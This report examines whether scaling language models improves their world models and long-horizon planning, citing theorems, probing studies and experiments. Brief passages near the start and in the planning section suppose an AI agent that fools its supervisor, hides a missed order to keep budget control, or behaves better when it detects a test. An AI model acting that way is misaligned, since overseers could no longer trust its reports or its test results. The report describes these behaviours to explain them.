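# Does Scaling Make AI Models Better at World Modelling and Long-Horizon Planning?

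## What scaling, world models and planning mean

Scaling an AI model means increasing its size, the data it learns from or the computing power it uses. A long-running question is whether scaling gives models a more accurate picture of the world and lets them plan further ahead. The answer affects how much work people can hand over without checking every step, and how far they can trust the checks they do make. An AI that foresees consequences well might also foresee what would fool its supervisor, the person or system that checks its work and decides whether to trust or correct it.

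An AI agent, meaning a model that acts as well as answers, might be put in charge of restocking a shop. The shop sells ten sacks of coffee a week and has forty on the shelf, and its supplier takes three weeks to deliver. This small job requires nearly every ability that people mean by "world models" and "planning", and an agent can have some of those abilities without the others.

### Four kinds of scaling

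Most of the models in this report are language models. They process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each model is a neural network whose parameters, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in the text so far and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

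Training sets the network's parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, the network works through a huge body of text and at each point assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The penalty for each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gave it (Greene 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). A token given a probability of one half has a penalty of 1 bit, and a token given one eighth has a penalty of 3 bits. The average penalty is the loss, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce it. (Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, 2 raised to the loss in bits.) If a text reads "the shop ordered on the 1st and the coffee arrived on the", a network that has learned something about delivery times gets a smaller penalty on the next token than one that has learned only grammar. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki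 (2026), describes most other methods in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants, among other things. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do.

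Scaling a model can mean adding parameters, adding training data, or increasing training compute, which is the total arithmetic done in training. A bigger network and more text both require more compute, but compute can also grow while the network and text stay fixed, for instance through more reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits curves of performance against reinforcement learning compute and treats model size as a separate setting.

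The fourth kind happens after training, when whoever runs the model uses more compute on each answer. Usually the model produces written reasoning, which is step-by-step text before the answer, also called chain of thought. Every extra token requires another forward pass, which can draw on the text already there, so the model gets more computation and a place to store intermediate results ("forty on the shelf, minus thirty over three weeks, leaves ten"). Another way is to run the model many times and choose among the answers.

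Some newer designs complicate this account. The LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network sends its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token, which increases computation per token without adding parameters or text.

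### Representing the present and predicting what comes next

The idea of a world model is older than AI. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. The term now means information inside a system that lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to its own actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model more precisely as any approximation, with bounded error, of the function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.

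In the shop, the state is forty sacks on the shelf and none on the way. If the agent orders forty more today, a world model predicts that the shop will have fifty sacks in three weeks, after selling thirty and receiving the delivery. If the agent waits to order until ten sacks are left, the model predicts that the shop will run out a week later and have none for the next two weeks.

The knowledge that there are forty sacks is instead a state representation, which is internal information about how things are now. An agent could have the right count but not know that deliveries take three weeks. It could also know how long deliveries take but lose track of an order that is already on its way, and order twice.

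Tracking the present and predicting the future are harder to separate in a working system than in a definition, because much of the present is hidden and the agent has to predict some of it. The day after an order goes out, for example, the shelf looks the same as if nobody had ordered anything. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the standard way to handle this. The agent starts from its last estimate of the state, predicts how its own action changed that state, and corrects the prediction when a new observation arrives.

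Researchers have used "world model" both for representing the state of the world and for predicting how actions change it, which accounts for some of the confusion. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts the literature into work on understanding the world and work on predicting its future. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the same split and notes that either ability can fail while the other works. A video generator may produce realistic futures and still be useless for control because it loses track of whatever is out of view. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) limits itself to the representation of states and leaves the effects of actions for later work. Richens and colleagues require a world model to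 predict those effects. Their sense is the one that matters for planning, because choosing between ordering now and ordering next week requires predicting the result of each as well as knowing what is on the shelf.

To look for a state representation, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads one fact, such as a board position or the number of sacks, from the larger model's internal activity. Because probes find things rather easily, Li and colleagues add conditions for counting a result as meaningful. The probe must be simple, usually linear, because a complicated one might work out the answer by itself. The fact must not be just as easy to read from the raw input. If the prompt contains "40 sacks", finding the number 40 inside the network is not evidence of a state representation. The network must also use what the probe finds. If an experimenter changes the internal figure from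 40 to 5 and the agent's order stays the same, the network was not using that figure to decide the order.

### Planning, carrying out, and looking ahead

An agent with a world model can plan by simulation. It tries out several sequences of actions internally, compares the predicted results, takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again once it sees what happened. Zhu describes this loop as model predictive control, a method from engineering. In this example, the agent might decide to order forty sacks every four weeks, starting next week when thirty are left. Each delivery would then arrive just as the shelf empties, which works in theory but leaves no spare stock.

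Whether the coffee plan works in the shop depends on execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In its example of an agent that books flights, planning is deciding to check times, baggage rules and reviews in a sensible order, and execution is looking each one up and combining the results. The coffee plan calls for thirteen orders a year. An agent that planned them correctly but typed 400 instead of 40 on the ninth would have failed at execution. A planning failure can look the same from the outside, because it also leaves the shop with the wrong amount of coffee.

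Plans also differ in where they are made. An agent may write out its reasoning week by week before it acts. If it instead replies at once with a date and a quantity that already allow for three weeks of sales, any planning took place in the network's internal activity, which is called latent planning. A supervisor can read written reasoning, although the text need not match the computation that led to the answer. Latent planning leaves no text to read, so detecting it takes probes or similar tools.

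The horizon of a plan or task is how far ahead it reaches, and a figure for it means little without its unit. Richens and colleagues count sub-goals that an agent must achieve in order. Sinha and colleagues count steps, and define a model's horizon length as the step at which its chance of having made no mistake drops below a threshold, normally one half. The research organisation METR uses working time. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is based on this measure. A task can be short in working time but have effects far in the future. Placing a coffee order takes a person perhaps five minutes, but its consequences arrive three weeks later. A model could therefore have a time horizon of many hours and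 still be poor at judging what its actions will lead to next month.

A long plan also doesn't have to be a strategic one. Strategic planning takes into account delayed consequences and how other agents will respond. Planning a shop's coffee orders for a year takes hardly any strategy if demand is steady. But if a rival cuts its prices whenever the shop looks empty, and the supplier charges more for rush orders, even a plan of two or three moves has to include guesses about what both of them will do.

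The agent might also predict how the owner will respond to its weekly stock report. If the report is wrong because the agent miscounted, that is an error. Scheming is deliberately misleading supervisors to pursue a goal they would not approve, for example by hiding a missed order to keep control of the budget. A related ability is evaluation awareness, which means being able to tell a test from real use. An agent with it might notice that the coffee shop was a simulation and behave better there than it would with real stock.

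### What can count as evidence about size

A same-family comparison tests models of different sizes that one developer built with nearly the same recipe, so that size is the main difference between them. For this reason, Sinha and colleagues test Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which includes versions with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma 3 family, which has versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for the second stage of training, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and includes separate experiments on compute and data.

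Successive releases are much weaker evidence about the effect of size. Between one flagship model and the next, a developer may change the parameter count, the training text, the amount of reinforcement learning, the length of the written reasoning and the available tools. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that a recent acceleration in the best scores roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning at the leading companies. Size may have contributed too, but a chart of scores by release date measures only the combined effect of everything developers changed. For someone deciding whether to trust the newest model, that combined effect may be more useful to know than the effect of size alone.

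Comparisons within a model family also have limits. Models in the same family can differ in more than size, since developers sometimes train the small ones on the output of the large ones. Families also offer few sizes to compare. Sinha and colleagues had at most four per family and declined to fit a scaling law to them. Developers of the strongest models seldom publish a range of sizes built to one recipe, so the cleanest comparisons mostly involve models well below the frontier.

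Even a clean comparison doesn't show what the larger model has gained, because a high score can come from memory. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table. It is never wrong, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes a similar dispute over language models in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. Some researchers believe that these models learn a compressed, usable representation of the world, while others attribute their success to "approximate retrieval" from memorised training data. A middle possibility, which Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", is that the models learn many separate rules of thumb that cover most cases but don't form one consistent picture. Larger networks can hold more facts and more rules of thumb, so a score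 that rises with size is consistent with all of these accounts.

Zhu raises another weakness of prediction scores. A model may predict most of what it observes but miss the part that matters for decisions. If a model forecast every till receipt correctly but got the delivery time wrong, its average score would be excellent, but the shop would run out of coffee.

The usual remedy is to change something that a memorised answer would not cover. Suppose the coffee agent only follows the rule "order when thirty sacks are left". While deliveries take three weeks, it behaves exactly like an agent that predicts the consequences of its orders. Then the supplier announces that deliveries will take five weeks. The predicting agent now orders when fifty sacks are left, while the rule-following agent still waits for thirty and leaves the shop without coffee for two weeks.

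## Why reaching distant goals requires an accurate world model

Richens and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of goals, an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of sub-goals must contain an accurate world model, whatever its design or training. Scaling therefore can't make agents better at reaching such distant goals without also making them better at predicting what their actions lead to. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing and reacting doesn't need an internal model of its surroundings.

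### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

The proof assumes an idealised environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. Goals can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

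The theorem allows the agent's success rate to fall short of the best possible agent's by up to a fraction δ, called the failure rate, on any goal of depth n or less. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

Suppose someone wants to find out what the coffee agent has learned about late deliveries, but can only watch what it does. They offer it a choice of two goals: place ten orders and have at most r of them arrive late, or place ten orders and have more than r arrive late. The first goal must begin with an email to the supplier and the second with a phone call, so the agent's first action shows which goal it chose. If 30% of orders come late, the chance of at most two late deliveries in ten is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A competent agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most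 r" when r is 3. The agent switches at the median number of late deliveries, here three in ten, so the estimated rate of late deliveries is 0.3.

More orders make the estimate finer. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because near the median the two goals are almost equally likely to succeed and the worse choice costs little. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome reconstructs the whole transition function from behaviour alone. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

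|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an even chance (P = 0.5) and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n = 11, 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.024 when n = 1001. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many sub-goals. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals of depth 1001 has an error of at most 0.071, slightly below the 0.075 limit for an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101.

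The guarantee is far weaker for rare events. If the supplier goes on strike once in every thousand orders, the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions without representing strikes at all. The permitted error falls below the true probability only when goals have more than about 2,200 sub-goals. Moderately long goals thus require an agent to model common consequences accurately, but only very long goals require the same accuracy for rare ones.

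Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need an accurate world model. Richens and colleagues prove this for goals that must come true directly after the first action. To choose the best action, the agent only has to rank its options by how likely each is to achieve the goal. If a phone call gets an immediate answer from the supplier more often than an email does, the agent should call, whether calls work 90% or 20% of the time. An observer may therefore learn nothing about the transition probabilities from even a perfect agent of this kind.

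The theorem's assumption that an agent stays within its failure rate on every goal is strong, since real agents often do well at some goals and fail completely at others. The researchers tested what happens when the assumption is false, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on longer and longer recordings of random behaviour, repeating each experiment ten times with fresh recordings. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent kept its average failure rate to 4%. With more training data, agents could handle deeper goals and the recovered model was more accurate, but the environment was tiny and the experiments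 did not test the effect of network size.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many agents choose their actions partly at random, and most don't see everything that matters. The original proof excluded both kinds of agent, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to cover them.

The extension requires randomised agents to have a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin at every choice between two options would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet nothing could be learned from its choices. Below that limit, the guarantee is still looser than the original theorem's guarantee for deterministic agents. With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error can reach 0.079, compared with 0.053 under the original theorem.

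Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. For example, the coffee agent could choose between a late delivery on the next order and three punctual deliveries in a row. If 30% of orders come late, three punctual deliveries have a 34% chance, so the agent should choose them. Four in a row have only a 24% chance, so it should choose the late delivery instead. If the agent always chooses correctly, these two choices show that the chance of lateness is between about 28% and 32%. The error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n with goals like these, which is faster than in the original result.

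The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline and refer to the true state of the world, which somebody else could check. After its opening move the agent can wander at random, since it will complete the required trials sooner or later, perhaps without noticing. It only needs to know which of the two alternatives is more likely to come true. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such a world would not need to know the transition probabilities at all. Cifuentes adds that penalising slowness might also make the result false. The coffee agent has deadlines and works from incomplete stock records, so the extension is less reassuring for a case like that than its title suggests.

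### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an observer could compute the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the agent itself uses them to plan. Li and colleagues required evidence that a network uses the information a probe finds inside it, and the theorem provides no comparable evidence. The proof relies on a fairly small set of either-or goals, and a list of the right answers to those goals would encode the probabilities but be useless for restocking a shop.

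An agent that meets the theorem's full assumption is much less likely to rely on a list of answers. The number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no list could hold an answer for each. The agent has to work out its answers from something more compact, most obviously knowledge of what each action does. This makes it likely, but does not prove, that a very general agent uses its world model.

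The theorem also covers new goals in a familiar environment, but adapting to a change in the environment is harder. When the coffee supplier moves from three-week to five-week deliveries, the transition probabilities change. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which showed that adapting to enough such changes requires a causal model, and therefore strictly more knowledge than the transition function contains.

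The larger gap for the question of scale is that the theorem assumes an agent is competent at distant goals and concludes that its world model is accurate. Parameters, training data and compute don't appear in the bound. If a bigger network still fails at distant goals, the theorem doesn't require its world model to be accurate. Scaling could even improve a model's predictions without lengthening its plans, unless greater accuracy also makes it worthwhile to look further ahead.

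### How accuracy limits the useful horizon

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) report in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a more accurate model lets an agent plan usefully over a longer horizon. They study agents that collect a reward at each step. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The effective horizon is about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to ten steps and γ = 0.99 to a hundred.

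The task fixes the true discount factor, γ*, but the agent may plan with a smaller one. It estimates the transition probabilities from m observations of each action in each state, then plans as though the estimates were exact. Its planning loss is the gap between the reward it can expect and the reward from the best plan. With probability at least 1 − ε, this loss is no more than

R(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2K/ε) / (2m) )

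R is the largest possible reward per step. K is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of policies that could be best at that horizon. A policy is a complete rule for which action to take in each state.

The first term is the loss from short-sightedness. It shrinks as the agent plans further ahead and reaches zero when γ equals γ*. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. More observations reduce it and a longer horizon increases it. Extending the horizon from ten steps to a hundred multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ)² by a hundred, and offsetting that would take at least 10,000 times as many observations.

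A flawed model does more harm the further ahead an agent plans, for two reasons. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) point out in *POMRL* that errors in the model tend to accumulate along the planned path. Jiang and colleagues add that more policies could be optimal when the horizon is longer. An agent that maximizes only the next reward has the same best policy whatever the transition probabilities are. At a long enough horizon, almost any policy could be best under some set of probabilities, so the agent has more chances to pick one that looks good only because the model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues liken this to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data.

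The best planning horizon balances the harm from ignoring later outcomes against the harm from relying on inaccurate predictions, and it lengthens as the world model improves. An agent that has seen only three coffee deliveries may do better planning for the next month than for the year, even if its owner cares about the whole year.

The bound is useful mainly for showing how the possible loss varies with the horizon and the amount of data, because at long horizons and with little data its second term can be many times larger than any loss that could actually occur. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) derives a bound that is tighter when the learned model meets a condition on its quality. That bound also accounts for how much the agent's actions affect what happens next, since a flawed model does less damage when those actions have little effect.

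Experiments support the general pattern. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and gave agents between 5 and 50 short recordings to learn from. In almost every environment, the best planning horizon tended to grow with the amount of data. Although the true discount factor was 0.99, the best one for planning averaged less than 0.65, which corresponds to a surprisingly short horizon of under three steps.

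Another of their experiments more closely resembles giving a model more compute when it answers. The agent had an accurate simulator of RockSample, a standard test problem, but the problem was too large to search completely. It chose each action after simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. The best search depth increased with the number of simulations, so extra compute made it worthwhile to look further ahead with the same simulator.

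Data from other tasks can also help. Khetarpal and colleagues studied agents that face a series of related tasks and found that good prior knowledge of what the tasks have in common allows longer plans in each one. Pretraining on text about thousands of shops may similarly help a language model plan further ahead when it runs one, although the agents in the study used small tables of probabilities. None of these experiments varied the size of a network.

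### When the less accurate model planned better

Researchers usually judge a neural world model by its one-step prediction error. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a case where the model with the lowest error was the wrong choice for reaching distant goals.

Singh was reproducing LeWorldModel, a network with 18 million parameters that compresses an image into 192 numbers and predicts how those numbers change after an action. A planner tries out action sequences in the network, then keeps and refines the most promising ones. In the test environment, TwoRoom, a dot must reach a target in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared the developers' released version with two retrained versions, an early one and a corrected one. The early one received only one in five of the actions whose effects it had to predict, while the corrected one received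 them all. The table gives one-step error relative to a forecast that nothing moves, and distance to the goal in frames of recorded movement.

| Version | One-step error | Success, 25 frames away | Success, 100 frames away (50 steps allowed) | Success, 100 frames away (150 steps allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' release | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
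| Corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random moves | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

More accurate versions of the model succeeded more often at reaching nearby goals, but the least accurate of the three did best on distant ones, by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. The other two overshot, and with 50 steps they finished farther from the target on average than random moves did. Singh suggests that a more accurate model may lead the planner to commit to extreme actions, but did not test this.

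There are good reasons to be cautious about the reversal. The least accurate version received one frame of context and the others received three, so context length might explain the result instead of accuracy. Singh trained each version only once and ran 50 attempts per condition, in a single simple environment. The differences at 25 frames were not statistically significant. The distant goals were also unusual, because they came only from recordings in which the program that collected the data had run out of time. All three versions were nearly the same size, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding parameters.

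The experiment also doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which measures a goal's depth by its number of sub-goals. Reaching a single spot has a depth of one however long the walk, and at that depth the bound guarantees nothing. The setting of Jiang and colleagues is different too, because the planner in this experiment always looked 25 frames ahead instead of adjusting its horizon to suit the model.

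Singh does show that average one-step error can be a poor guide to long-range planning, which is consistent with Zhu's warning about prediction scores. Pretraining loss is also an average of one-step errors, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee that a larger language model has improved at the predictions that matter for a plan.

### Whether size brings the missing accuracy

Larger networks might improve in the right places if they learn things that smaller ones miss. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that larger networks do learn such things. They start from the published curves that relate loss to network size and training data. If those curves continue to hold, a small network cannot match a sufficiently large one even with unlimited data, so the large network must learn some things that the small one cannot.

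To find out which part, they analyse a simplified network that learns many tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and a feature's value is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within the task. A network with room for N features learns the N most valuable. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features are then worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature.

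Forgetting is part of the explanation. A small network learns a little from each rare example, but updates from common tasks overwrite that learning before the next rare example arrives. A large network has already learned the common tasks well, so they cause only weak updates, and what it learns from rare examples can build up.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks, a comparison and a form of arithmetic, into ordinary text at rates ranging from about a thousand examples per batch to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the infrequent tasks. These models also solved examples they had not seen in training, so they had learned the rules. This is close to a same-family comparison, although the smallest model had half as many layers as the others.

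If rare consequences of actions behave like rare tasks, larger networks should have more accurate world models where the bound of Richens and colleagues is weakest. Rare consequences matter more in long plans. A strike that affects one order in a thousand hardly matters to an agent placing a single order, but an agent placing a thousand orders has a 63% chance of being affected at least once. Larger networks could therefore plausibly make longer plans because their world models are more accurate.

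It is still a conjecture. Actions did not change an environment in either invented task, and tests of language models as simulators are more direct evidence on that point. Huang and colleagues call their explanation one of several that probably work together, and they did not test larger models or models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. They add that showing a network more examples of a rare task may be more efficient than enlarging it, so extra data on strikes could replace extra parameters.

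Another difficulty is that pretraining prioritizes patterns by how much they improve prediction. Learning to predict an invoice misprint could improve a network's predictions as much as learning to predict an equally rare strike that would ruin the shop, and the theory gives no reason to expect a larger network to learn about the strike first.

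## What larger models represent internally about the world

Probes recover information about places and dates more accurately from the internal activity of larger language models than from that of smaller ones. The gains are uneven, and some may come from clues in the input rather than a better picture of the world. Nearly all of this evidence concerns how things are rather than how actions would change them.

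### Reading a fact and changing it

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model tracks how much coffee the shop has left. They write several thousand short histories of deliveries and sales that imply the number of sacks left without stating it. They run each history through the network without changing its parameters, and record the internal activity of one layer at the final token. This activity is a list of numbers, 4,096 in Meta's smallest Llama-2 model and 8,192 in the largest.

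The researcher then fits a probe to most of the histories, often 80%. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. If A is the recorded activity, Y the true answers and W the weights, one common method chooses the W that minimizes

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the probe's squared error. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorize individual histories. The researcher then tests the probe on the remaining histories and repeats the procedure at other layers. The score is usually accuracy for categories, such as black or white, and R² for quantities. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

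A high probe score means only that a simple calculation can extract the fact from the network's activity. Editing that activity is a stronger test because it can show whether the network uses the fact. The researcher alters the activity partway through the network until the probe gives a different stock level, then lets the remaining layers run. The result is evidence that the network uses the fact only if the output changes to match the new stock level, since crude damage to the network could also change the output.

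### Boards inside game-playing networks

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which discs are black.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network only on lists of Othello moves. Each move was an arbitrary token, and the network received no information about the rules or the shape of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible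 opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A small nonlinear probe misclassified 26.2% of squares in an untrained network and 1.7% in the trained one. Even an untrained network's activations retain some information about the moves, so the drop in error matters more than the 1.7% alone. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares even in the trained network.

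Editing the network's internal board gave clearer evidence. The team changed one square and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The method worked equally well on another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

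In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe can read the state of an Othello board from a model's activations if it labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. The labels matter because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a linear probe can't convert between these labels and the disc colours. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) puts the error of these probes below 10%.

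Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, rescored both kinds of linear probe against a baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored later colour changes. The baseline got about 80% of squares right. The black-or-white probe got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks captures. The mine-or-yours probe got 99%, which is strong evidence that it does.

A network that learned Sudoku stores its board in an even less obvious form. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer network on step-by-step solutions until it completed 97.5% of new puzzles correctly. Probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a given digit was already in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. Those facts determine whether a move is legal. When the researchers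 edited the network's activity to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, the network's preferred move changed in 99% of cases.

A probe can therefore score poorly because the researcher looked for the right information in the wrong form. This makes it harder to compare networks of different sizes, because a larger network might hold the same facts as a smaller one in a form that is easier or harder for a probe to read. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested only one size of network.

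Yuan and Søgaard compared model sizes in Othello, but they measured illegal moves instead of how accurately a probe could read the board. They trained small, medium and large versions of several models from random parameters, all on 20,000 games, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of parameter count. Larger versions made fewer illegal moves, particularly after training on random games.

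More data nearly eliminated the advantage. After training on the full set of random games, all seven models made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Differences between model families could also outweigh size. With 20,000 random games and no earlier training on language, GPT-2 had an error rate of 27%, compared with 35% for the generally larger Llama-2.

### Maps and dates in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for something closer to general knowledge than a board game, which is a small world with complete rules. They tested three versions of Llama-2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places around the world through each model, recorded the activity at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from it. They did the same for places in the United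 States and New York City, and trained other probes to predict the dates of historical figures' deaths, artistic works and news headlines.

The scores rose with every increase in size on all six sets of names. With ten times as many parameters, R² rose slightly on the worldwide set, from 0.88 to 0.91, and much more on headlines, from 0.56 to 0.75. Larger models also give the probe a longer list of numbers to work with, which may explain some of the improvement even though the researchers scored it on new names.

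Training data seems to matter as well. Scores also rose with size in the Pythia family, which ranged from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, but were far below Llama-2's. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap comes mainly from the amount of training text, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama-2.

A probe could score well at locating places even if the model contained no map, because the model might store only which country each place is in and the probe could learn where the countries are from its training examples. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe and tested it on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing would score 0.5 on average.

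The error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when a country was left out of the probe's training data. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position, which is weak evidence for a real map. The results also offer little support for an effect of size. The error on missing countries was 0.170 for the smallest model, 0.156 for the middle one and 0.164 for the largest, and the results for missing US states were nearly identical at all three sizes. Dates did improve with size. For headlines from a year left out of the probe's training data, the error fell from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.20 in the largest.

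Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons that tracked place or time. They fixed one such neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model at different values while the model completed a sentence about when a song, film or book came out. This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. The model evidently uses some of its information about time, although this experiment didn't compare models of different sizes.

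### How much of the score comes from spelling

Place names contain geographical clues. For example, "Iowa's Dallas County", one of the names in the test, includes the state. Garg measured how well such clues predict location by training a readout on only the two- to four-character sequences in each name, without a language model. Its R² was 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States.

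The range between the spelling score and a perfect score is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe score − spelling score) / (1 − spelling score)

For the largest model's world map, this is 0.30 divided by 0.39, or 77%. The table combines Gurnee and Tegmark's scores with Garg's re-analysis.

| What the probe predicts | R², 7 billion | R², 13 billion | R², 70 billion | R², spelling alone | Headroom recovered, 7 billion | Headroom recovered, 70 billion |
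|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.33 | none | 4% |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

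The percentages are approximate. A better readout of the spelling would lower them, and dropping Garg's assumption that a perfect score is possible would raise them.

For New York, accounting for spelling changes the conclusion about model size. Gurnee and Tegmark took the largest model's better score there as a hint that large enough models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that this score falls within the spelling score's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). The largest model may just be better at using the borough or number that many of the names include.

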